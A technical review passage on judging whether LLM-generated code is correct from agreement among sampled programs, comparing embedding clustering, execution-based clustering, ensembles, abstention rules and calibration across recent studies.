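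Very light edits barely change a program's embedding. *CreativeBench* (2026) measured distances with a model from the CodeXEmbed family. On the same scale of 100, renaming one variable moved a program by 0.08, reformatting it by 0.45 and adding a short comment by 0.75. But lengthening the comments from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 3.3, about 40% of the average distance between different language models' solutions to the same task (8.1). This is a good reason to delete comments before clustering.

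Embedding models that do equally well at code search can differ greatly in how far inert-code rewrites move a program, so a good search score does not guarantee few false splits. Sun and colleagues also tested search across programming languages, where a search succeeds if the ten closest programs include a solution to the same problem. Voyage-Code-3 and Jina-Code-1.5B both succeeded 98.5% of the time, but strong inert-code rewrites moved programs three times as far in Jina-Code-1.5B as in Voyage-Code-3.

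Models that were better at finding other solutions to the same problem tended to be worse at finding other programs by the same author (correlation −0.93). UniXcoder found a solution to the same problem in only 12.6% of searches, but found a program by the same author in 88.8%. A model like this would probably cluster samples by coding style.

Small shifts are not always a good sign either. Embeddings from OpenAI's older Ada-002 moved less than any other model's under strong control-flow rewrites, yet only half of the searches using them found a solution to the same problem. If a model gives all programs similar embeddings, every shift will be small, including those that should be large. A shift is therefore informative only when compared with the distances between programs that behave differently.

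These results also do not show whether a loop and a recursive version would share a cluster, because replacing a `for` loop with recursion is a much larger change than turning it into a `while` loop. If an embedding model did ignore the difference between loops and recursion, all ten of the analyst's programs would fall into one cluster and the share would be 1.0. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) found control flow more troublesome in tests of systems trained to recognise programs that do the same thing. Loop changes caused the largest losses for five detectors on one collection of programs, while changes to constants caused the largest losses for all nine detectors tested on another. Those systems make a trained yes-or-no decision, so their losses are not directly comparable to shifts in cosine similarity.

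### Small edits that change behaviour

Rewrites that preserve behaviour can only reveal false splits. To study false merges, researchers need pairs of programs that look alike and behave differently.

Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, built such pairs for 939 Python tasks. Each task has a description, a correct program and up to four faulty copies. Every faulty copy contains one targeted edit, such as a changed comparison or a missing check for an edge case, and fails at least one test. Kapoor and Khan ranked all 4,694 programs by their similarity to each description and recorded how often a correct program came first:

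| Faulty copies of the correct program | Gemini Embedding 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Guessing among near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 61.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 21.4% | 20% |

Both models are excellent at finding code for the right purpose. But when four faulty copies are present, the better model does only moderately better than guessing, and the other does barely better.

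Kapoor and Khan stress that the correct program scored below at least one of its faulty copies in 67% of tasks with the Gemini model and 78% with the Qwen model. Guessing would give about 80%, so these rates show that the embeddings carry little information about which version is correct, not that the models tend to score faulty code higher. The median gap in similarity between the correct program and its highest-scoring faulty copy was only 0.002.

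Wrong comparisons, like those in the analyst's four faulty loops, were the hardest faults to detect. Across 23 embedding configurations, the copy with the wrong comparison scored at least as high as the correct program 48% of the time. The size of the edit made almost no difference to detection, and combining two to four faults in one program did not make them easier to detect.

*ExecRetrieval* compares programs with descriptions, whereas clustering compares programs with each other. Two programs can be equally similar to a description and still lie far apart. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing functions that had a security flaw with their repaired versions. The cosine similarities were typically between 0.97 and 0.99, which is a shift of 1 to 3. Strong changes to format and names caused an average shift of more than 4 in each of the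 14 models that Sun and colleagues tested.

This comparison is rough because the two studies used different programs and mostly different models. It suggests, however, that fixing a security hole can change a program's embedding less than rewriting the program without changing its behaviour. When that happens, no similarity threshold can group the programs correctly.

*Cluster Purge Loss* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for mutants, the altered copies of a program that developers use to check their tests. It hypothesises that trained models place all mutants of one program close together but do not properly separate those that still behave like the original from those that do not.

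A language model's own mistakes may look different from single planted edits. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 embedding models on 3,414 solutions that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 342 contest problems in five programming languages. Of these solutions, 1,065 passed every test. The paper compared rankings in searches whose top ten results contained both correct and failed solutions to the problem. When the query was a description, a failed solution outranked the best correct one more than 55% of the time with every embedding model. When the query was a program in another language, the figure ranged from 43% to 59%.

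Failed solutions outnumbered correct ones by more than two to one, so a ranking that ignored correctness would also often put a failure first. As with the planted faults, similarity to the request does not seem to raise the rank of wrong programs, but it does little to lower it.

The analyst can check an embedding model in an afternoon. She takes a few past queries she knows are correct, writes two or three harmless variants of each, and adds copies with typical mistakes, such as a wrong boundary or a missing filter. If the faulty copies are closer to the original than the harmless variants are, adjusting the threshold will not separate the two groups correctly.

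### Training on behaviour

If the cause is what embedding models learn, different training might help. In *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write variants of existing programs, and checked the variants by running them. Some variants kept the original behaviour, and others changed it but kept the style and structure. Li and colleagues then used a similarity threshold to decide whether two programs were equivalent.

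The embedding model BGE-M3 labelled almost every pair as equivalent. On look-alike pairs that behave differently, it scored 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it on an ordinary collection where solutions to the same problem count as matches raised the score only to 0.15. Training it on the checked variants raised the score to 0.74, and it still labelled all the equivalent pairs correctly. A second model, bge-en-icl, improved from 0.03 to 0.56 on the same kind of data, and from 0.39 to 0.98 on variants of the HumanEval problems.

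These large gains show that embeddings can represent more about behaviour than they do after standard training. But the same process generated the training and test variants, so the models may have learned to recognise patterns specific to that process. The look-alikes also needed only moderate overlap with the original, which for the first collection meant a score above 0.4 out of 1 on a standard measure of code similarity. Many probably differ from the original by much more than one character, so the results do not show that the trained models would separate `<` from `<=`.

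An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that embedding similarity tracks program behaviour. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) trained language models on edits that preserve behaviour and edits that alter it, then tested them on kinds of edit left out of training. With one common training method, Llama2-7B scored 96 out of 100 at recognising rewritten loops as equivalent, but only 3 at recognising that a flipped comparison changes the result. Another method raised the flipped-comparison score to 19 but cut the loop score to 10. These models made yes-or-no decisions about pairs of programs, so the results apply to embeddings only by analogy.

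Another idea is to train on execution traces, which record how a program's variables change as it runs. *COSET* (Wang and Christodorescu, 2019) reports that DYPRO, a model that uses traces, identified the algorithm in a program 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the best model that used only source code. Renaming variables changed none of DYPRO's predictions. However, DYPRO needs a trace of each program it embeds, so using it requires running every candidate, which embeddings are supposed to avoid.

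TRACED, a newer method, uses traces only during training. *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers* (Paulsen, Papadakis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with training on plain-language descriptions of each program's purpose. Both versions started from the same small model and used the same roughly 18,000 C programs. Traces scored 0.858 out of 1 at finding other solutions to the same problem, and descriptions scored 0.855. Traces did better at classifying programs by topic and slightly worse at detecting security flaws. Knowing a program's purpose helps with most of these tasks, so the similar scores don't show whether traces would help to distinguish near-identical programs.

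### Ranking requests without deciding equivalence

Confidence scores can arguably be useful even when the clusters are wrong. If the analyst only wants to know which of her hundred requests to check first, it is enough that the sample embeddings are more scattered when the model is unsure.

The reply has some force. Much uncertainty does show in a program's text. If the model is unsure whether to count patients or hospital stays, half of the queries will group rows by patient and the other half will not, and an embedding may well pick up the difference. A method can also miss many disagreements and still rank requests fairly well. Suppose that half of the requests get a correct answer and all their samples share a cluster, so their share is 1.0. The other half get a wrong answer, and their samples always disagree, but the embeddings detect only a fraction $f$ of these disagreements. The undetected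 ones also get a share of 1.0. If ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUROC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

An embedding that detects 60% of the disagreements scores 0.8, which would be a respectable result.

The top of the ranking would still include wrong answers. Out of 100 requests, 70 have answers with a share of 1.0, but 20 of those answers are wrong and their disagreements went undetected. Even if the analyst accepts only answers with a share of 1.0, 29% of them will be wrong, and she can't set a stricter threshold. A method that detects 95% of the disagreements would reduce this to about 5%.

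This calculation also leaves out false splits, which can reverse the confidence ranking of two requests. Suppose that all ten programs for one request are correct but use four different structures, and the largest cluster has four members. For another request, the ten programs are nearly identical loops, but five use `<` and five use `<=`. The embedding method gives the first request a confidence of 0.4 and the second 1.0, so the analyst would spend her time checking the request whose programs are all correct.

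## When agreement between samples means the answer is right

Suppose the clusters are perfect and the analyst has drawn enough samples to measure every cluster's share precisely. If the largest cluster has a share of 0.9, the model produces that cluster's behaviour nine times in ten. How likely that behaviour is to be right also depends on how often the model's wrong answers agree with one another, which no clustering method can measure.

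There is good reason to expect that wrong answers will seldom agree. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the premise of self-consistency as the idea that a complex problem has several routes to one correct answer, while errors diverge. Correct programs must return the same outputs even if they use different methods. A missing filter, a wrong date column and a faulty join will usually each produce a different count.

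Let $p$ be the probability that a sample is correct, and $c$ the probability that two incorrect samples behave alike. Two samples are both correct with probability $p^2$, and they are both wrong but in agreement with probability $(1-p)^2c$. So

$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{two samples agree}] = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,c}$$

| Chance that a sample is correct | Errors scatter ($c = 0.05$) | Half of error pairs match ($c = 0.5$) | All errors match ($c = 1$) |
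|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 27% | 16% |

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right if the model's errors scatter, even when the model is right only 30% of the time. It is weak evidence if the errors coincide, and in the bottom row it is evidence against the answer. The assumption that errors scatter therefore matters most on hard requests, where the user most needs a warning.

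On many tasks, wrong answers vary enough between samples for agreement to be useful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) looked for ways to detect the mistakes of an on-device Apple model. Agreement among five samples was the only signal that worked well on both trivia questions and arithmetic word problems. Compared with the best signal that needed less compute, its AUROC was 0.19 higher on trivia and 0.11 higher on arithmetic.

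### Nine queries with the same mistake

Suppose the analyst asks how many patients the hospital readmitted last year. The database records 400 readmissions of 310 patients, because some patients came back more than once. Nine of the ten sampled queries count readmissions and return 400. The tenth counts each patient once and returns 310, which is what she asked for.

The largest cluster's share is 0.9, and the method returns a wrong query with high confidence. The clustering is correct, so running the queries would give the same 9–1 split. The wrong programs that passed the functional clustering threshold on HumanEval also came from misread prompts.

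The tenth query can still help the analyst find the error. If she read one query from each cluster, she would see that they differ only by a `DISTINCT`, which would lead her to the misread word. If all ten queries had counted readmissions, she would have had no such clue.

### How independent samples come to share an error

Errors can also coincide because a wrong method is popular. Suppose the task is to find the fewest coins worth 1, 3 or 4 that add up to a given amount. A common shortcut is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. For 6, this gives 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. Programs that use this shortcut all return the same wrong answers, however different their code looks.

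Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently and so could check each other. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, review a classic model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why this hope often fails. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Two independently written programs both fail on a random input $X$ with probability

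$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance adds to it whenever some inputs are harder than others. If programs fail on 10% of inputs on average and all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together 1% of the time. If instead half of all programs fail on each of the hardest fifth of inputs and none fail on the rest, the average is still 10%, but two programs fail together 5% of the time.

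Almeida and colleagues had 14 language models write programs for three old contest problems, and the programs' failures overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. On one problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, nearly all the models had trouble with the same tests. Only 12% of the commercial models' usable programs passed every test, compared with 74% of usable human programs from an online archive. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models could not meet requirements such as the exact output format. Their data record only whether a program passed each test, so they do not show how often two failing programs returned the same wrong output.

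### Models whose samples vary little

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured directly how often wrong answers match. The measure is an estimate of $c$. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, then

$$\hat c = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong answers are identical, the share of pairs that match, $\hat c$, is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. Althoubi tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often for both models on all five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, $\hat c$ rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

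Reasoning also made wrong answers less common. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors, but the samples are less likely to disagree when an error occurs.

Checking for agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues examined questions where all 15 samples agreed with the model's main answer and were wrong. On these errors semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on errors where the samples varied. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95, and found that agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and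 0.52 for two models.

A model can be more consistent without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them, although the two models had similar accuracy overall. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options, a factor that does not exist when the samples are programs.

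Whether agreement means the answer is right also depends on how hard the task is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that AI agents that repeat the same sequence of actions are usually right more often. But on hard tasks, the automatic scorer marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those were scoring mistakes, leaving about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases.

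### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

If two sampled programs return different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong output. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to derive a bound relating incoherence to the error rate. Incoherence, $I$, is the probability that two sampled programs return different outputs on a random input. The error rate, $E$, is the probability that one sampled program returns a wrong output on a random input.

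If each input has exactly one correct output, two programs that return different outputs can't both be right. The chance that they differ is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

$$I \le E + E = 2E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \ge \frac{I}{2}$$

Suppose ten programs split 7–3 and the two clusters disagree on every input. Two random draws from these ten differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, so the error rate is at least half that, 21%. Perfect clusters give a stronger bound of 30%, because at most one cluster can be correct and at least three of the ten programs are therefore wrong. The largest cluster's share is thus the most that can be correct. The proportion of correct samples is 70% if the larger cluster is right, 30% if the smaller one is and zero if neither is.

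When all ten programs agree, incoherence is zero, so the lower bound on the error rate is also zero, and the actual error rate could be as high as 100%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks with any errors, 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval showed some disagreement. On tasks without disagreement, the average error rate was 19% for MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement was therefore evidence of correctness, but checking for disagreement missed much of the error on MBPP.

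Detection also depended on how much the samples varied. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks detected rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at 1. Increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised that share from 72% to 81%, at five times the cost.

Embedding distance doesn't even give a lower bound on the error rate. The bound requires an input on which two programs return different outputs, and embeddings don't identify one. If five programs use a loop and five use recursion, their embeddings may form two distant clusters. Treating that distance as disagreement gives an incoherence of 0.5 and a minimum error rate of 25%, but all ten programs may be correct.

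### Tasks with several correct behaviours

The bound also fails when an input has more than one correct output, because correct programs can then disagree. For example, if two diagnoses tie for tenth place, two correct programs can return different lists of a hospital's ten most common diagnoses. Valentin and colleagues assume a single correct behaviour for each task, so their guarantee against false alarms does not cover requests like this one.

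A different problem arises when the request is unclear but the user has one meaning in mind. "Readmission" may or may not include a planned return for chemotherapy. If the samples are split between the two readings, a low share is a useful sign that the analyst should rewrite the request. But the share can be high even when the user meant something else, because the model may always pick the same reading, as it might with "last year".

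### Asking different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, a second model may make a different one. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* gives an example in which a program must step backwards through a list until it has collected every number from 1 to $k$, then return the number of steps. Three programs from Qwen3-8B all counted only the numbers between 1 and $k$, so they agreed on a wrong answer. GLM4-9B also failed, but in a different way, so pooling the two models' programs revealed a disagreement.

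The paper measured how often sampled programs share the same wrong behaviour on easy LiveCodeBench problems. It drew six programs per problem and considered only problems where at least three were wrong. When all six came from one model, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three came from each model, the figure fell to 6%. Five matching programs must then include at least two from each model, so both models have to make the same mistake.

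The proposed score, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the models' distributions over behaviours and takes the entropy of the result. For $L$ models this equals

$$H_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H_\ell + \text{JSD}$$

where $H_\ell$ is the entropy of model $\ell$ alone and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the models differ. If each of two models always gives the same answer but their answers differ, both single-model entropies are zero. The ensemble's entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the largest share is 0.5. The same thing happens if one of the two models is right, so an ensemble can also reduce confidence in a correct answer.

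In the main experiment, each score used 12 programs clustered by execution, either all from one model or six from each of two. The table shows what proportion of correct answers each score accepted at a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong ones:

| Main model | Partner | Main model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
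| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

These are large gains for the same number of samples, but they depend on which model is the baseline. Entropy from Qwen3-8B alone had a correlation of −0.67 with correctness. Adding GLM4-9B strengthened it to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74. Adding the smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B made no difference.

Different models can also share errors. In an exploratory check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, but the result suggests that agreement from a second provider's model may not be independent evidence that an answer is right.

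Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, describe a "popularity trap" in ensembles of up to ten models. Choosing the programs most similar to the others, including by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, favoured common but incorrect solutions. Choosing a varied set solved up to 95% of what a perfect choice from the pool could have. But this method picks several programs per problem and relies on tests to show whether any of them works, so a user who must choose one program without running it can't use it.

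Asking one model for different solutions also adds variety. *DivAlgo* (2026) scored sets of programs by roughly how many distinct algorithms they contained. The most varied single model scored 4.84 and a pool of 24 models scored 6.69, but one model prompted repeatedly for new approaches scored 8.83. Samples prompted this way may expose a shared mistake. But the share of them giving a particular answer no longer shows how often the model would give it by default, so it doesn't measure confidence as defined earlier.

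### Turning a share into a probability

Converting the share of samples that agree into a probability of being correct requires known results, because shared errors vary by model and task. The analyst collects past requests with trusted answers, computes the share for each and records whether the returned query was right. If the query was right for 41 of the 50 requests with shares above 0.9, the estimated probability of being correct at that level of agreement is 0.82. With only 50 requests, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.69 to 0.90.

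The labels must record whether the query answered the question. Comparing the samples' execution results with each other, as she did to choose a similarity threshold, would not reveal a misreading that all the queries share.

The resulting probability is an average over similar requests, so it depends on the mix of requests. Suppose 65 of 100 routine requests produce full agreement, and 60 of those 65 answers are right. A share of 1.0 then means a 92% chance of being correct. In a harder project, the samples might fully agree on only 35 of 100 requests, with a right answer on 15 and the same wrong answer on 20, so a share of 1.0 would mean a 43% chance of being correct.

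### An abstention rule with a guarantee

A user who only needs to decide when to abstain can calibrate a threshold directly. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CodeRefuser. The system removes generated tests that look invalid because many programs crash or disagree on them, then clusters the programs by their outputs on the remaining tests. It refuses the task if no cluster's share of the programs is high enough.

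Their measure of risk is the chance that $k$ randomly chosen samples are all wrong. If $c$ of $n$ samples pass trusted tests, where $c$ is now a count, the estimate is

$$H@k = \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If four of ten samples are correct and $k = 3$, the probability that three samples drawn at random are all wrong is 20/120, or 0.17. This is below the default tolerance, $\alpha = 0.2$, so the model may attempt the task even though most of its programs are wrong. The guarantee therefore covers whether the model can solve the task within three attempts, not whether the program it returns is correct.

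To choose the threshold, Zhou and colleagues use a statistical framework called Learn Then Test:

1. Sample programs for a set of calibration tasks with trusted tests, and compute $H@k$ for each task.
2. For each candidate threshold, compute the average risk $\hat R$, counting refused tasks as zero.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true average risk at that threshold exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Keep only the thresholds for which the test rejects this hypothesis, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried.

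A threshold that passes keeps the average risk on new tasks at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ ($\delta$ is 0.1 by default). The theorem behind this guarantee covers only the average, although Zhou and colleagues also state it as a guarantee for each individual task. Refused tasks count as zero risk in this average, so a rule that refuses half of all tasks could meet a limit of 0.2 even if the tasks it accepts have an average risk of 0.4.

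The test needs a fair amount of data. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a p-value of

$$e^{-2m(\alpha - \hat R)^2}$$

for $m$ calibration tasks and an observed risk $\hat R$ below $\alpha$. With the analyst's thirty past requests and an observed risk of zero, the p-value is 0.09. That just meets the limit of 0.1 if she tests a single threshold. With 300 requests and an observed risk of 0.1, it is 0.0025, which is low enough to allow for forty thresholds.

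The guarantee doesn't require a good score, so the analyst could apply the same procedure to shares from embedding clusters. A poor score would make the rule refuse more tasks, perhaps all of them. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the rule had to refuse over 80% of tasks to meet the limit when it used a score based on token probabilities, but only 30% when it used the share from executed programs.

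The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same source as the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues calibrated the rule on MBPP and applied it to HumanEval. The risk mostly stayed within the limit, but the proportion of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder. For another model, WizardCoder, it rose from 61% to 72%. Both test sets contain short Python problems, so switching to hospital queries would be a much larger change. The method also assumes that each task has one deterministic solution.

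### Trying again when confidence is low

A system might respond to low confidence by generating a new answer instead of abstaining. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small code models on HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench. They estimated uncertainty with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy is high. If the probe predicted high entropy, the model generated another answer, up to five in all.

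This lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. Rakasi and colleagues explain that the retries often replaced correct first answers with incorrect random ones. Retrying until a program passed the tests raised the share by 6 to 26 points in all six combinations.

The HumanEval results come from only 31 problems, so a 3-point drop is a single problem. The retries that used tests had an advantage, because passing the tests was both the signal to stop and the measure of success. A probe is also a weaker signal than a share computed from samples.

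Even so, the explanation also applies to the share. A low share doesn't identify the error in the model's answer, and a new set of samples comes from the same distribution as the old one. If the analyst keeps drawing sets of ten until one reaches a share of 0.8, she will eventually get one by luck. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to use a more demanding check, which for the analyst means running the query or reading it herself.

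## How well embedding agreement predicts correctness in experiments

Embeddings can help with selection, ranking and calibration. Selection means choosing which of the analyst's ten queries to use, so it compares only samples for the same request. Ranking (measured by AUROC) and calibration (measured by calibration error) use scores from many requests.

None of the five studies closest to the analyst's method reports how well the share of samples in the largest embedding cluster predicts whether code is correct. Ontalvilla and colleagues find that cluster for every problem, but they test only whether the program they take from it is correct. Bouchard and colleagues don't form clusters. They test the ranking and calibration of the average cosine similarity between an answer and ten other samples. The closest tests are in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*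 and the work of Ren and colleagues, which both use the entropy of embedding clusters instead of the share. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, an older system built to hide programs from developers when the model seems unsure. It combines embedding similarity with three other measures.

The studies also disagree about what counts as a correct answer:

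| Study | What the embeddings provide | Samples | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontalvilla and colleagues | A chosen answer | 1 to 256 | The chosen answer is right |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Average cosine similarity | 10 | The model's main answer passes all tests |
| *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation* | Entropy of clusters | 12 | Average fraction of tests that the samples pass |
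| Ren and colleagues | Entropy of clusters | 100 | For AUROC, at least one sample passes |
| Li and colleagues | One of four similarity measures | 20 | At least one sample passes |

### Choosing an answer

Embedding-Based Agreement, the system of Ontalvilla and colleagues, chooses better programs than random selection does. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that the chosen program solves when Qwen-Embedding-8B supplies the vectors:

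| Model that wrote the programs | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 66.0 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 70B | 79.9 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 8B | 83.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.8 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 4.1-point gain for Llama 8B means about seven more solved problems. With eight samples, close to the analyst's ten, the gains are between 1.3 and 2.7 points.

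For Llama 70B, the gain peaked at 2.2 points with 64 samples and fell to 0.7 with 256. The embedding model seems to have caused the drop, because it did not occur with other embeddings. With 256 samples, Google's Gemma embeddings reached 82.4% and Llama's own hidden states reached 83.0%. An embedding model that works well for one generator may therefore work less well for another, even on the same problems.

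An alternative to using embeddings is to show the generator all its samples and ask it to pick the most consistent one. With eight samples, this was more accurate than embeddings for Llama 8B (70.0% vs. 68.7%) but less accurate for Qwen 8B (84.2% vs. 86.2%). With 64 samples, embeddings were more accurate for both models, because the generator's choices became less accurate as the list grew.

Mathematics problems allow a comparison with exact voting, because their final answers can be counted. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a single sample from Llama 8B is right 52.8% of the time. With 256 samples, accuracy rises to 63.9% by clustering embeddings of full responses, 69.2% by clustering embeddings of extracted answers, and 71.9% by exact voting. Clustering full responses therefore gains 11 points, compared with 19 for exact voting. Programs have no short final answer to extract unless someone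 runs them, so the full-response result is probably the better guide to how much accuracy embeddings lose on code.

Embeddings did better than exact voting in one situation, when Llama 8B produced only four samples. Clustering the extracted answers then reached 60.1%, compared with 58.2% for exact voting. One possible reason is that exact voting counts two ways of writing the same fraction as different answers, which matters more when there are few votes.

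Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that clustering adds only marginally to a simpler rule, which returns the sample nearest the centre of all the samples. Their results support this for one of the two models they tested:

| Rule, with 256 samples on MATH500 | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| Nearest to the overall centre | 63.9 | 85.3 |
| Nearest to the centre of the largest cluster | 63.9 | 89.9 |
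| Farthest from the overall centre | 30.0 | 74.7 |

For Qwen 8B, the simpler rule gains less than one point and clustering gains more than five. Perhaps Qwen's responses form separate groups, so that the overall centre falls between them, while Llama's responses spread around a single centre. In that case, the size of the largest cluster would be more meaningful for Qwen than for Llama. This comparison did not include HumanEval, so it is unclear which pattern is typical of code.

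The bottom row shows that an unusual response is much more likely to be wrong. But the farthest of 256 samples is an extreme case and may be garbled or incomplete, so this is weak evidence about two ordinary samples that differ slightly.

A method that chooses well among samples for the same request may still be poor at ranking requests by confidence. False splits, where clustering separates equivalent outputs, can make one request look more doubtful than another without changing which of its ten samples the analyst chooses.

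### Ranking answers by average similarity

Bouchard and colleagues ran the largest test of ranking, using five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems (1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL). For each problem, the model wrote a main answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then generated ten samples at temperature 1. The cosine score is the average similarity between the main answer and the samples, measured with a code embedding model from Jina.

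The equivalence rate is the fraction of the ten samples that an equivalence judge considers to behave like the main answer. Of all the scores in the study, it is the most similar to a largest-cluster share, although it counts matches with the main answer even when another behaviour is more common. CodeBLEU, a formula for code similarity, compares the programs' wording, syntax and flow of data without a trained embedding model. The last score in the table uses only the main answer's token probabilities and looks at the point where the model was least sure of the next token. The ranges cover the five models:

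| Score | Python AUROC | Java AUROC | SQL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Average CodeBLEU | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not available |
| Judged equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Entropy of the judge's clusters | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |

Embedding agreement predicts correctness better than chance, since every cosine result is above 0.5. On Python, the cosine score averages 0.76 over the five models, and the judge's equivalence rate averages 0.85. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the cosine score ranks the incorrect one higher about one time in four, compared with about one in seven for the equivalence rate.

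The judge's lead is smaller in the other languages, and cosine similarity sometimes wins. On Java, cosine similarity beats the equivalence rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.645 against 0.616), but CodeBLEU scores 0.690, the best result of any method for that model. On SQL, cosine similarity beats the equivalence rate for Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.726 against 0.702) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.665 against 0.657). With 270 problems, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The entropy of the judge's clusters beats cosine similarity on SQL for all five models, with the largest gap for GPT-4o-mini (0.840 against 0.705).

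CodeBLEU beats cosine similarity in all ten combinations of model and language where both are available. The study used only one embedding model, so a better one might reverse this. Still, the result suggests trying a plain measure of code overlap before assuming that a trained embedding will do better.

Scoring an output by its least certain token predicts correctness better than cosine similarity for four of the five models on Python and all five on Java, and it requires no extra samples. Cosine similarity is the better predictor for four of the five models on SQL, and it also works with services that don't provide token probabilities.

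More samples would probably not help the cosine score much. On Python, its AUROC levelled off after about three samples for most models, while the judge-based scores kept improving noticeably up to about five. If sampling noise were the main problem, the cosine score should have kept improving too, so the limit seems to come from what the similarities measure.

### Why the cosine scores are poorly calibrated

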